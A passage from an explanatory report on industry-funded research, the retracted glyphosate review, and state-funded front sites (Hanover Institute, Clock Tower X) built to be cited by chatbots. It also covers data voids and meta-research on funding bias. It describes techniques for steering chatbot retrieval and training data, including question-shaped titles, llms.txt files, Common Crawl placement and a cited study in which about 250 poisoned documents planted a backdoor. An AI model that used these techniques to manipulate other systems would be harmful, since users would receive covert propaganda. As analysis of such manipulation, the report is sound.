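- Van den Berg relied on old litigation documents and did not disclose the possible biases of the people who requested the retraction.

The point about access answers part of the retraction notice, since the authors could not review studies they could not obtain. Their confident conclusion still rested on evidence from one company with a stake in the result. Later reviewers' agreement bears on whether the conclusion was right, but not on who wrote the paper. The journal also did not need to prove an error, because the guidelines it followed let editors retract a paper when they lose confidence in its integrity, as Borgert and colleagues themselves explain.

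Borgert and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the investigation. Van den Berg wrote to Williams, the only surviving author, and got no reply. They say van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgments, who could have explained who wrote what. He has refused to reverse the decision, which he describes as fully independent.

Both sides have interests to declare. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, as Kaurov disclosed, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. These ties are a reason to check how Kaurov and Oreskes classified citations, but they do not affect the emails, which anyone can read.

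Of the 66 authors who want the retraction reversed, 56 declared nothing. The other ten reported employment, consulting or involvement in legal or regulatory proceedings connected with glyphosate in the past five years. Borgert reported only involvement in proceedings. The statement names no companies, so readers would need to find the Undark interview to learn that Borgert's clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. Borgert told Undark that Monsanto had no part in the article, but also hoped that Bayer or another body would pay the open-access fee of more than $6,400 at the journal that had first accepted it. The authors also disclosed using AI to assemble their summaries into a rough first draft.

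### Two more papers under investigation

Some of the later reviews that Borgert and colleagues cite also have disputed origins. In June 2026, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis was examining two papers in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. They are a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review by a group led by Helmut Greim. Kaurov considers them more important for regulation than the 2000 review, and notes that a 2018 document from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites both.

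The evidence differs between the two papers. For the Greim paper, it comes from the *Monsanto Papers*, a collection that the plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum put online. The collection includes a list of Monsanto employee David Saltmiras's activities in 2015, and one entry reads "ghost wrote cancer review paper Greim et al. (2015)". But Saltmiras was a named co-author, as Bayer points out, so readers could see that Monsanto had taken part, though not how much of the paper was his. Another co-author, Christian Strupp, stands by the paper.

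Kirkland denies that the 2013 paper was ghostwritten, and points to its statement that he and Kier were solely responsible for the writing. The US magazine Mother Jones obtained an EPA memo that contradicts this. According to *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, the EPA had known of Monsanto's ghostwriting for nearly a decade, did not tell the public and kept relying on the paper.

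Greim and the current editor-in-chief of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* both signed the call to reverse the retraction, and the call cites Greim's paper as support. It also cites a 2016 paper by "four independent expert panels", with Williams as first author, and lists a 2018 erratum to that paper in its references. Also in 2018, three glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received an expression of concern and long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's involvement. As with the Risperdal trial that appeared in six journals, there is less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

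### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

None of this shows that glyphosate is dangerous. The chemist Oliver Jones notes in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments that unclear authorship doesn't make results wrong. Regulators also examined the underlying studies directly. The EPA maintains that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The European Chemicals Agency declined to classify it as a carcinogen in 2017 and proposed no change in 2022. Borgert and colleagues list EFSA's 2023 assessment among those that agree with the review.

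IARC classified glyphosate in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans", its Group 2A. Retraction Watch wrote "possibly" in its 2025 article, which is IARC's label for the weaker Group 2B. Nestle's post repeated the error in a quotation, and Shaw also made it, despite correctly giving the group as 2A. Retraction Watch used the right wording in June 2026. A search system that chose the classification by counting these pages could easily get it wrong.

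IARC grades the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators such as the EPA also estimate the risk at the doses people receive. Their conclusions can therefore differ without contradicting each other. Shaw, for example, considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen but thinks the dose from food residues is negligible and that farm workers face a significantly greater risk. This difference in method does not explain the whole disagreement, because the European Chemicals Agency also classifies hazards without estimating the risk at particular doses, and it disagrees with IARC.

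The EPA is still reviewing glyphosate. A US appeals court had ordered it to reconsider an earlier finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer, with a decision due by October 2026. In September the agency and the US health department expanded the review (Gillam, 2026, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*), and the EPA took comments until 23 November on which studies to consider. That month a federal health institute published three documents that allies of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented as new evidence of harm. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) found no new data in them. Kennedy was once co-counsel in a lawsuit against Monsanto, so a system that weighs interests has to look at government sources too.

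### What a retrieval system could have known

The table shows what a search system like today's could have found about the 2000 review, and where, in three different years.

| Year | Available information | Where to find it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Monsanto supplied studies and scientific help | The review's acknowledgments | Any public evidence that its staff wrote the text |
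| 2018 | The emails, the company's denial, the college's finding and EFSA's response | Court documents and news reports | A retraction notice from the journal |
| 2026 | The retraction, its reasons and the campaign against it | The journal's notice and news reports | A warning in many older documents that cite the review |

In 2005 the system could fairly have described the paper as a review that relied on the manufacturer's data and help, but it would have had no grounds to call it ghostwritten. It might also have had reason to be wary of the journal, which had a record of publishing tobacco-linked papers. According to TerraDaily, academics had written a letter in 2002 that questioned the journal's independence and raised specific concerns about Monsanto.

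The evidence was public by 2018, but a system would have had to search for the paper's title or authors to find it, beyond checking the article and its retraction status. Fortune (2017), for instance, had reported the plaintiffs' claim that Monsanto staff ghostwrote parts of the 2000 and 2013 papers and that the EPA had used both. A careful answer could have told the user about the emails and the company's denial, and relied on assessments by agencies that had examined the original studies.

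In 2026 the retraction notice makes the check much easier, as long as the system finds the right copy. Shortly after the retraction, AgFunderNews found that a Google search still returned an unmarked version on a US National Institutes of Health website. Finding the notice may not be enough either, because Labenbacher (2026) concluded that freely available AI tools could not reliably detect or flag retracted papers. A system that relies on retractions alone will also miss the dispute over the 2013 and 2015 papers, just as in 2018 it would have missed the emails about the 2000 review.

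## Institutes and news sites built to be cited by chatbots

Monsanto's staff helped write the glyphosate review for human readers, mainly toxicologists and regulators. By 2026 some sponsors were paying for reports meant largely for language models. The best-documented example is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website about Israel, Gaza and antisemitism that began publishing on 6 August 2026. Politico revealed its backing on 14 August, which the AI Incident Database lists as the date of *Incident 1659*.

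### The money behind the Hanover Institute

Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, hired Havas Media Germany, part of the international advertising group Havas. Havas hired Piro, a New York media company owned by its two founders. Piro's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) names LaPam as the client. Piro had to file it with the US Department of Justice under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do such work for foreign governments to disclose it. In July Hai Tran registered as a subcontractor to Piro, working as a "digital strategist" for a flat fee of $50,000. Tran founded Res, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots.

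Press reports put the value of Piro's work at $900,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on which work orders in the filings they count. An order dated 30 April covers a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. The Jerusalem Post found another order, dated 20 July, for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry, which brings the total to $1 million.

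These are contract values and don't prove payment. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* reported that Piro had received the $900,000, but Piro declared in its *Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 June, that it had received nothing so far. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* dates the smaller order to 20 June, but July is more likely because Piro notified the Justice Department of the extra order on 29 July.

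The July order seems to fit Hanover better than the video pilot does, and Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes the institute's articles as part of a $100,000 campaign. But the filings don't list either order as solely for Hanover, so its actual cost is unknown. Havas's part is harder to trace. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), Havas's US subsidiary had to itemise what it received on the Israeli account until it ended its registration in October 2025. The German company now pays American contractors directly and, as a foreign client, doesn't have to file anything.

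### A research institute without named researchers

Between 6 and 14 August, Hanover published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words. It released 73 of them on 12 and 13 August. All but one of the titles open with a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports have tables of contents, footnotes and a neutral tone. They cite sources such as the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, but don't link to them.

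404 Media ran three articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 articles through another detector, GPTZero, which flagged all of them, 11 with high confidence. Such tools make mistakes, but their agreement and the pace of publication make heavy use of AI very likely.

Hanover's slant is mostly in its framing. The Guardian counted 20 reports in which Hanover answered accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had ruled on them. In 55 reports, Hanover attributed casualty or aid figures, whether Israeli or Palestinian, to "a party to the events", which leaves the impression that little about Gaza can be established. It cited one study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times across 88 reports, including reports on land registration and the Gaza death toll. But Hanover doesn't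 simply repeat official positions. In one report, it said only weak evidence supports the theory, promoted by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is laid out like a careful study, with a sample, a coding method and a list of limitations. Hanover found that 19 of 36 popular YouTube videos stated at least one contested claim as fact. Of 50 such claims, 30 matched the Palestinian narrative and 19 the Israeli one. One of the 30 was the Guardian's statement that Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians in Gaza and that the real toll was probably much higher. Hanover found essentially no antisemitic tropes in the videos, yet its conclusion raises the possibility that they feed antisemitism. A summary of the report could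 mislead readers even if every count in it is correct.

The site also had an llms.txt file, which gives AI systems a description of a site and instructions for reading it. The version the Guardian archived on 13 August was Res's standard file and didn't describe Hanover. Hanover later put up one written for the site. Piro's agreement with Havas doesn't mention influencing AI, so the evidence of that purpose comes from the file, the titles worded like questions, and Piro's own advertising, in which it offers to write content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

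Hanover's reports have no named authors, and the Guardian found no legal entity, address or staff for it. Hanover argues on its website that readers should judge a finding by its sources, not its author, and that the subject attracts harassment. Harassment is a real risk, but anonymity prevents readers from checking the researchers' qualifications and other ties. Hanover adds that the work "is not anonymous" in the sense that matters, because a notice at the foot of every page names Piro, Havas and LaPam. It describes itself as government-funded and says it therefore doesn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Hanover previously said on its funding page that it had no external funding, and it maintains that this was true at the time.

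Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation. Israel's foreign ministry denies that the state conducts influence operations in the United States and says it follows American law.

Hanover is a borderline case of astroturfed expertise. Readers can learn who is behind it at the bottom of the page, but the name, layout and format suggest an independent institute. The Guardian found no new reports after the first press coverage. The U.S. Department of Justice lists further materials that Piro filed as late as 4 September, but these may be late copies of the August reports.

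### The Clock Tower X websites

Hanover followed a larger project by Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* describes Clock Tower X's August 2025 contract to work for Israel. The firm agreed to deploy websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" and to achieve at least 50 million advertising impressions a month. The contract also ties the firm's evaluation to changes in audience sentiment and provides for placing messages with Salem Media Network, where Parscale is an executive.

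Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) put the contract's value at $46.5 million. The filings give the same total. The Guardian found that Havas had paid Clock Tower X $15 million by March 2026, and the firm's own filing (Clock Tower X, 2026) schedules $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. The schedule labels every monthly payment "Digital Advertising", so much of the money may have gone to ordinary advertising, and $46.5 million is not a reliable estimate of what it costs to influence chatbots.

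The Guardian counted seven sites, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* counted nine, and the Washington Examiner counted at least 11. They include Allyvia, which promotes the US-Israeli alliance, Paxpoint, which stresses Israel's commitment to peace, and two fact-checking sites. According to Axios, Parscale's team designed them using tests by Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests. Market Brew built an imitation AI platform to see which pages it picked up, and pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. A chatbot that judges reliability by those features would rate such a page highly regardless of who paid for it.

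Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, says nobody can persuade AI systems directly and that the work only makes facts "eligible" for retrieval. That is a fair description of the technique, but the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation also misled policy makers by choosing which facts to put forward.

The sites may also reach models through training. The Guardian found 294 entries from seven of them in the July 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that supplies training data to AI developers. Developers could have used these pages, but the entries don't show that any did. Drop Site News calls the entries "a drop in the bucket" of the collection but cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. A vast number of other pages discuss Israel, so the study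 doesn't show that 250 articles could change how a model describes the country.

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to affect search results and chatbots, but denied running a "foreign influence campaign". "You didn't 'uncover' anything," Parscale said, because the firm's filings had disclosed the sites. Each of the 11 also has a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. Although the sponsorship was public, each site has its own name and apparent mission, so someone who found two of them could easily take them for separate organisations that happened to agree.

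### The same service for companies

Companies can buy these techniques too. Res advertises to firms that sell to other businesses, and Piro offers brands what it calls AI Story Optimization. Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn that Piro finds where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and strengthens the signals that AI systems use. According to 404 Media, Piro also says it ranks forum threads, video transcripts and reviews by how much they affect chatbots' answers about a client.

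A company that improves its own website in this way is doing ordinary marketing. But Piro also offers to publish on what it calls "trusted third-party properties we build". Such a site would resemble a front group unless it named the client prominently. Piro's advertising shows that the service is available, but it isn't evidence that any company has used it to hide its role.

If the $100,000 order did pay for Hanover, an institute with 124 reports cost about one ten-thousandth of the nearly $1 billion that Philip Morris International pledged to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. At that price, a trade association or a medium-sized company could afford several such institutes.

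### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian operation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The users disguised their location and generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute uses its "sovereignty index" to praise Russia and disparage the West.

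Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the institute's list of experts included at least three current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never heard of the institute. Much of its academic work appears to be copied and misattributed. The institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied this, and the institute did not address the denial when it disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. Brandt works for the Council, whose reputation the institute had used, but UNICEF's denial is independent of the Council.

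According to Meta, the operators also tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic platforms. A search system that treated the platform as reliable could then treat the paper as reliable too. The operation had a modest reach, and the evidence concerns social media more than chatbots. Still, comparing it with Hanover shows a problem with rewarding pages for listing recognised experts. Hanover named its sponsor but listed no experts, so a system that did this would rank it below the Burke Institute, which listed experts without saying who sponsored it.

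### What chatbots did with the sites

Several newsrooms asked chatbots questions to see whether they would cite Hanover or the Clock Tower X sites. The results vary.

| Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover |
| The Jerusalem Post | Whether Israel's army is the most moral | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini didn't cite it; Grok used no sources |
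| Midlane | Similar questions | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity didn't use Hanover |
| The Guardian | New research from Hanover, by name | ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned of a controversy over funding |
| Drop Site News | Whether closer US military cooperation with Israel is beneficial | Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source |
| Drop Site News | Latest news from Paxpoint, by name | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged the sponsor; Perplexity and Copilot didn't |
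| Axios | A question using wording from a Clock Tower X site | ChatGPT cited none of the sites |
| Washington Examiner | Prompts meant to elicit citations | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of the sites |

The results can differ without contradicting one another. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches through outside services, so its results can vary from one moment to the next. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating a question often retrieved different pages. The tests show that some chatbots sometimes cite these sites, but they are too few to show how often. A citation also doesn't show that a model learned anything from the sites in training, a caution that Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* attributes to Politico.

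Midlane credited Politico's tests to Piro, probably after misreading "PI", the name of Politico's newsletter, in Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* A chatbot that relied on Midlane's article would report that Israel's own contractor had measured the campaign's success.

### The interests of those who exposed them

Responsible Statecraft is the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy and often criticises American support for Israel. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a research associate at the institute, reported on Hanover and is also the main outside critic in the Guardian's article. The institute's website carries the opening of Drop Site's investigation, and ChatGPT's warning about Hanover linked to Quincy's reporting. A reader might mistake these for four independent sources,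 although the institute had a part in each.

However, anyone can check the central facts in the filings. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper with no obvious reason to embarrass Israel, did so and confirmed the chain from LaPam to Piro. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), published by another Israeli outlet, Ynet, took its counts of reports and words from the Guardian, so it doesn't independently confirm them. More speculative claims, such as Cleveland-Stout's prediction that Hanover would continue to influence chatbots' answers, deserve more caution.

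### Data voids

A data void is a topic with few pages about it, or few from independent sources. If an interested party has written most of the pages on that topic, a search system will probably retrieve that party's pages, however well it ranks results.

Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, but a narrow question about it can still have few pages that match it closely. Many pages discuss the conduct of Israel's army, for instance, but far fewer have a title close to "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" This would explain why Hanover and Piro favoured questions as titles. It may also explain ChatGPT's warning about Hanover. A search for the institute's name in early August would have found little except its own pages, but by late August journalists had written about it.

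The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses disinformation risks on websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), its researchers assessed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened.

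| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude therefore presented a contested or false claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. On Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from reporting no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

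GDI chose the questions because they fell into data voids, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. Some of the sources were openly Russian state media, which makes the study better evidence about weak coverage than about hidden sponsors. GDI proposes lists of sites for chatbots to exclude, and it has an interest in that remedy because it has long compiled such lists for advertisers. In its trial, a list of 191 sites almost entirely removed those sites from Claude's search results. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34, possibly because other pages carried the same claims.

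### How a disclosure disappears

Hanover and Clock Tower X put their disclosure notices at the bottom of the page. A Hanover report averages about 4,500 words, so the short extracts a model reads are unlikely to include the notice. The sponsor has then met its duty to disclose, but the disclosure reaches neither the model nor the user.

Drop Site's Paxpoint test was easy in this respect, because the question named the site and gave the chatbots a reason to look into it. Perplexity and Copilot still didn't mention the sponsor. A question about Gaza doesn't give a chatbot that reason. Cleveland-Stout says that when he raised the problem with Perplexity, he was told users could visit the website and judge it for themselves. Many won't, since 60% of searches end without a click, according to GDI.

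Cleveland-Stout considers training more worrying than retrieval, because a chatbot that repeats an argument learned in training may cite no source for the user to check. A system that retrieves the text could at least keep the notice with every extract, which training does not allow.

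## How much funding shifts published conclusions

Researchers measure how far funding shifts a literature by collecting many papers on one question, grouping them by funder and comparing how often each group reaches the conclusion that suits the sponsor. The difference is modest in drug trials and almost total in reviews of passive smoking.

### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. The only factor associated with finding no harm was an author's tie to the tobacco industry, according to Bero in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Barnes and Bero had expected the reviews that found no harm to be badly conducted, but the quality of the review showed no association with its conclusion, and neither did peer review, year of publication or the diseases covered. However, the estimate for quality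 was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Former BMJ editor Richard Smith writes in *Conflicts of Interest* (2020) that 37% of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and that authors with tobacco ties wrote three-quarters of those. Together with the odds ratio that Bero reports, these proportions imply roughly the following counts.

| Authors | Not harmful | Harmful | Total |
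|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

About 94% of the reviews by tobacco affiliates found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, which makes that conclusion seven times as common among affiliates. The odds ratio is much larger, at 88.4, because it compares odds of 29 to 2 with odds of 10 to 65, after adjusting for the other factors. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16.4 to 476.5. Bero's phrase "about 90 times more likely" describes odds, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the gap more than tenfold.

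Only 23% of the articles disclosed who funded them. Barnes and Bero identified the ties using their own database of researchers linked to the industry. If they had relied on funding statements, they would have counted some affiliates' reviews as unaffiliated.

Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with 100 from scientific journals. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six of the 11 symposia. Of the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles. Funding sources were disclosed in 22% of the symposium articles and 60% of the journal articles. Tobacco is an extreme case, because the companies paid for these articles as part of a plan to prolong a controversy.

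### Drug and device studies

The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives the main results as risk ratios, which divide the proportion of industry-sponsored studies with a given characteristic by the proportion of other studies with it.

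| What the papers compared | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Conclusions that favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Results on harms that favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

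A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The figure for harms is compatible with a large effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

Bero, the review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review itself rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

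The link between sponsorship and published results varies widely by type of study. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri et al., 2024) combined meta-studies that reputable medical journals published between 1998 and 2023. Sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a statistically significant finding that benefited the sponsor. With industry sponsorship, the odds of a significant result were 1.3 times as high in randomised trials and 22.4 times as high in observational studies, where researchers choose whom to compare and what to adjust for.

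Public bodies have interests too. Barrios and colleagues found only two studies that used observational data to measure how conflicts of interest affect conclusions in economics. In one, papers by authors affiliated with central banks reported larger benefits from quantitative easing, the banks' own policy of buying bonds to stimulate the economy, than other papers did. In the other, government-funded papers tended to find larger effects of public spending on growth.

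### Food, drink and e-cigarettes

Studies of nutrition research have found similar results in smaller samples. In a 2013 paper, Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues searched three databases for systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain, and compared the conclusions of reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. According to a summary by the German medical site DocCheck, industry-funded work often reported no link between the drinks and excess weight, even though the original studies pointed to one.

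Artificial sweeteners offer a better test because two industries benefit from opposite findings. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by its competitors reached unfavourable ones. If industry money merely went to more optimistic scientists, both groups should have leaned the same way, though eight reviews are a small sample.

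All four sweetener-funded reviews were favourable, compared with 15 of the other 23. The sweetener-funded reviews were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be favourable (risk ratio 1.52, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.06). However, 13 of the 23 disclosed no funding. Without those 13, four out of four sweetener-funded reviews were favourable against seven out of ten others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

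Funding does not always change the overall answer. Cochrane's 2025 review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* includes trials paid for by tobacco and vaping companies, because Cochrane requires reviewers to include studies regardless of funder. The reviewers repeated their analysis without those trials and reached the same conclusions. The answer therefore didn't depend on the industry's trials, though they may still have been biased. This is the most useful kind of check for a reader deciding whether to believe a claim, but it is possible only where enough independent trials exist.

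### Why conclusions shift more than results

The Cochrane risk ratio for conclusions is slightly higher than for results, but the confidence intervals overlap and the figures come from different sets of papers. The six papers that compared each study's conclusions with its results are better evidence. Their risk ratio of 0.83 means that if conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

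Researchers usually settle in advance how to calculate a trial's main result, but they have more freedom in writing the conclusion, where they decide which outcome to put first, how serious a side effect sounds and whether a small benefit matters. Smith describes a group of authors who repeatedly failed to tone down their conclusions when the *Annals of Internal Medicine* asked them to. When the editor, Frank Davidoff, phoned to find out why, they explained that their sponsors, whom the paper did not identify, didn't want the conclusions toned down.

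Review authors have even more freedom, since they choose which studies to include and how much weight to give each one. That would help explain why the gap is widest in the passive smoking reviews. Differences between subjects and industries may also explain part of it.

*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents a rarer case, a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions on second-hand smoke changed. Universities that accept tobacco money often argue that their academics keep the right to publish and to approve the final text. According to the paper, this argument misses the point because the industry funds work to get favourable messages published and spread.

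A language model that summarises an abstract will usually repeat the authors' conclusion, which is the part of a paper that a sponsor can influence most easily.

### Why sponsored trials score well on method

The Cochrane review and the surveys that Lima and colleagues cite both found that sponsored studies do as well as others on most standard checklist items, and better at blinding. Sponsors can afford this care and can still influence the outcome before or after the steps a checklist covers.

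A company that sponsors a drug trial chooses the question and the treatment to compare its drug with. Smith describes 69 industry-sponsored trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis. The sponsor's drug was as good as the alternative in three-quarters of them and better in the rest. Smith argues that if researchers are truly uncertain which of two treatments is better, trials should favour each about half the time. Sponsors' drugs should be favoured more often than that, because companies drop many of their failures before large trials begin. But the absence of a single worse result in 69 trials suggests that companies chose easy comparisons, left unfavourable trials unpublished or did both.

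After a study ends, a sponsor can decide which data readers see. In the early 1990s, tobacco companies wanted to discredit an influential Japanese study that linked second-hand smoke with lung cancer, so they paid for another, the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study, which the law firm Covington and Burling managed. Peter Lee, an industry consultant, published it as sole author in 1995 and acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, later reported that Lee's analysis had left out data that did not support its argument. Yano had kept the full data, which changed the conclusion. Reviewers could not have detected the omission by scoring the published article against a checklist. Lee had disclosed the funding but not who had run the study.

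### Undisclosed ties, including those in AI research

All these comparisons depend on knowing who paid. Smith and a student examined 3,642 articles in five leading medical journals and found that 52 of them, or 1.4%, declared a conflict of interest. Disclosure has since become more common but is still incomplete. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, a 2024 review of reviews, judged that about half of 40 reviews of measures against harm from gambling, alcohol and pesticides had some link to industry. Extra checks found undeclared links in four reviews, three of them on gambling. Of 89 reviews on ultra-processed food, 15 lacked a funding statement, a conflict-of-interest statement or both, so they could not be rated.

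Published comparisons of funded and independent papers normally count a secretly funded paper as independent. If such papers lean towards their sponsors, these comparisons understate the effect of funding. The sweetener reviews show no sign of this. Eight of the 13 that disclosed no funding were favourable, about the same proportion as among the publicly funded ones, but 13 reviews are too few to settle the matter.

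AI researchers have measured how common industry ties are in their own field, but not how much those ties shift conclusions. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced language models. In 27.65% of the papers, at least one author listed a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. They identified these ties by matching institution names, so their count leaves out grants, consulting fees and stock holdings. They also counted every company employee as conflicted, whether or not the paper concerned the employer's products. The field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, did not require authors at its conferences to disclose conflicts of interest.

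In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) looked at an article by 17 authors that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of the authors had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but the roles are public and easy to check. The omission deprived policymakers of a fact they would probably have wanted when deciding how far to rely on the article, though it doesn't refute the article's argument.

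### What an average says about a single paper

In *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who wrote extensively on money in science, said the funding effect holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale". In the example above, 50 of 100 independent studies and 64 of 100 sponsored ones are favourable. Even if bias accounts for the whole difference, 50 of the 64 would have been favourable anyway, and the risk ratio can't be used to identify the other 14.

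In research on third-generation contraceptive pills, studies' findings did not always match their funding. Smith reports that studies without industry funding, taken together, found about twice the risk of blood clots compared with older pills, although one of them found no increase. Three of four industry-funded studies found no increase. The fourth did find one, but statisticians paid by the industry reanalysed it repeatedly until the extra risk disappeared. Someone who believed every independent study and rejected every industry-funded one would have been wrong about at least one of each, whatever the true risk.

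The direction of cause is also uncertain. One team identified 70 articles on calcium channel blockers, a group of heart drugs, and surveyed their authors. Among supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones. The payments may have changed some authors' views, or manufacturers may have hired doctors who already liked their products, as the sugar trade may have done with its Harvard reviewers. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) similarly distinguishes the "funding effect," a term researchers coined for a statistical correlation, from the bias to which others often attribute it.

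Whether funding changes researchers' views or follows them matters less for deciding how much to trust a body of research than for judging the researchers. If a company pays only researchers who already agree with it, readers will see more work from that side than they otherwise would, even if every author is sincere.

### Whether funding belongs in a risk-of-bias assessment

People who compile systematic reviews rate each study's risk of bias, and they disagree about whether the study's funder should affect that rating. In 2013 Bero and the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued opposite sides in two Cochrane editorials.

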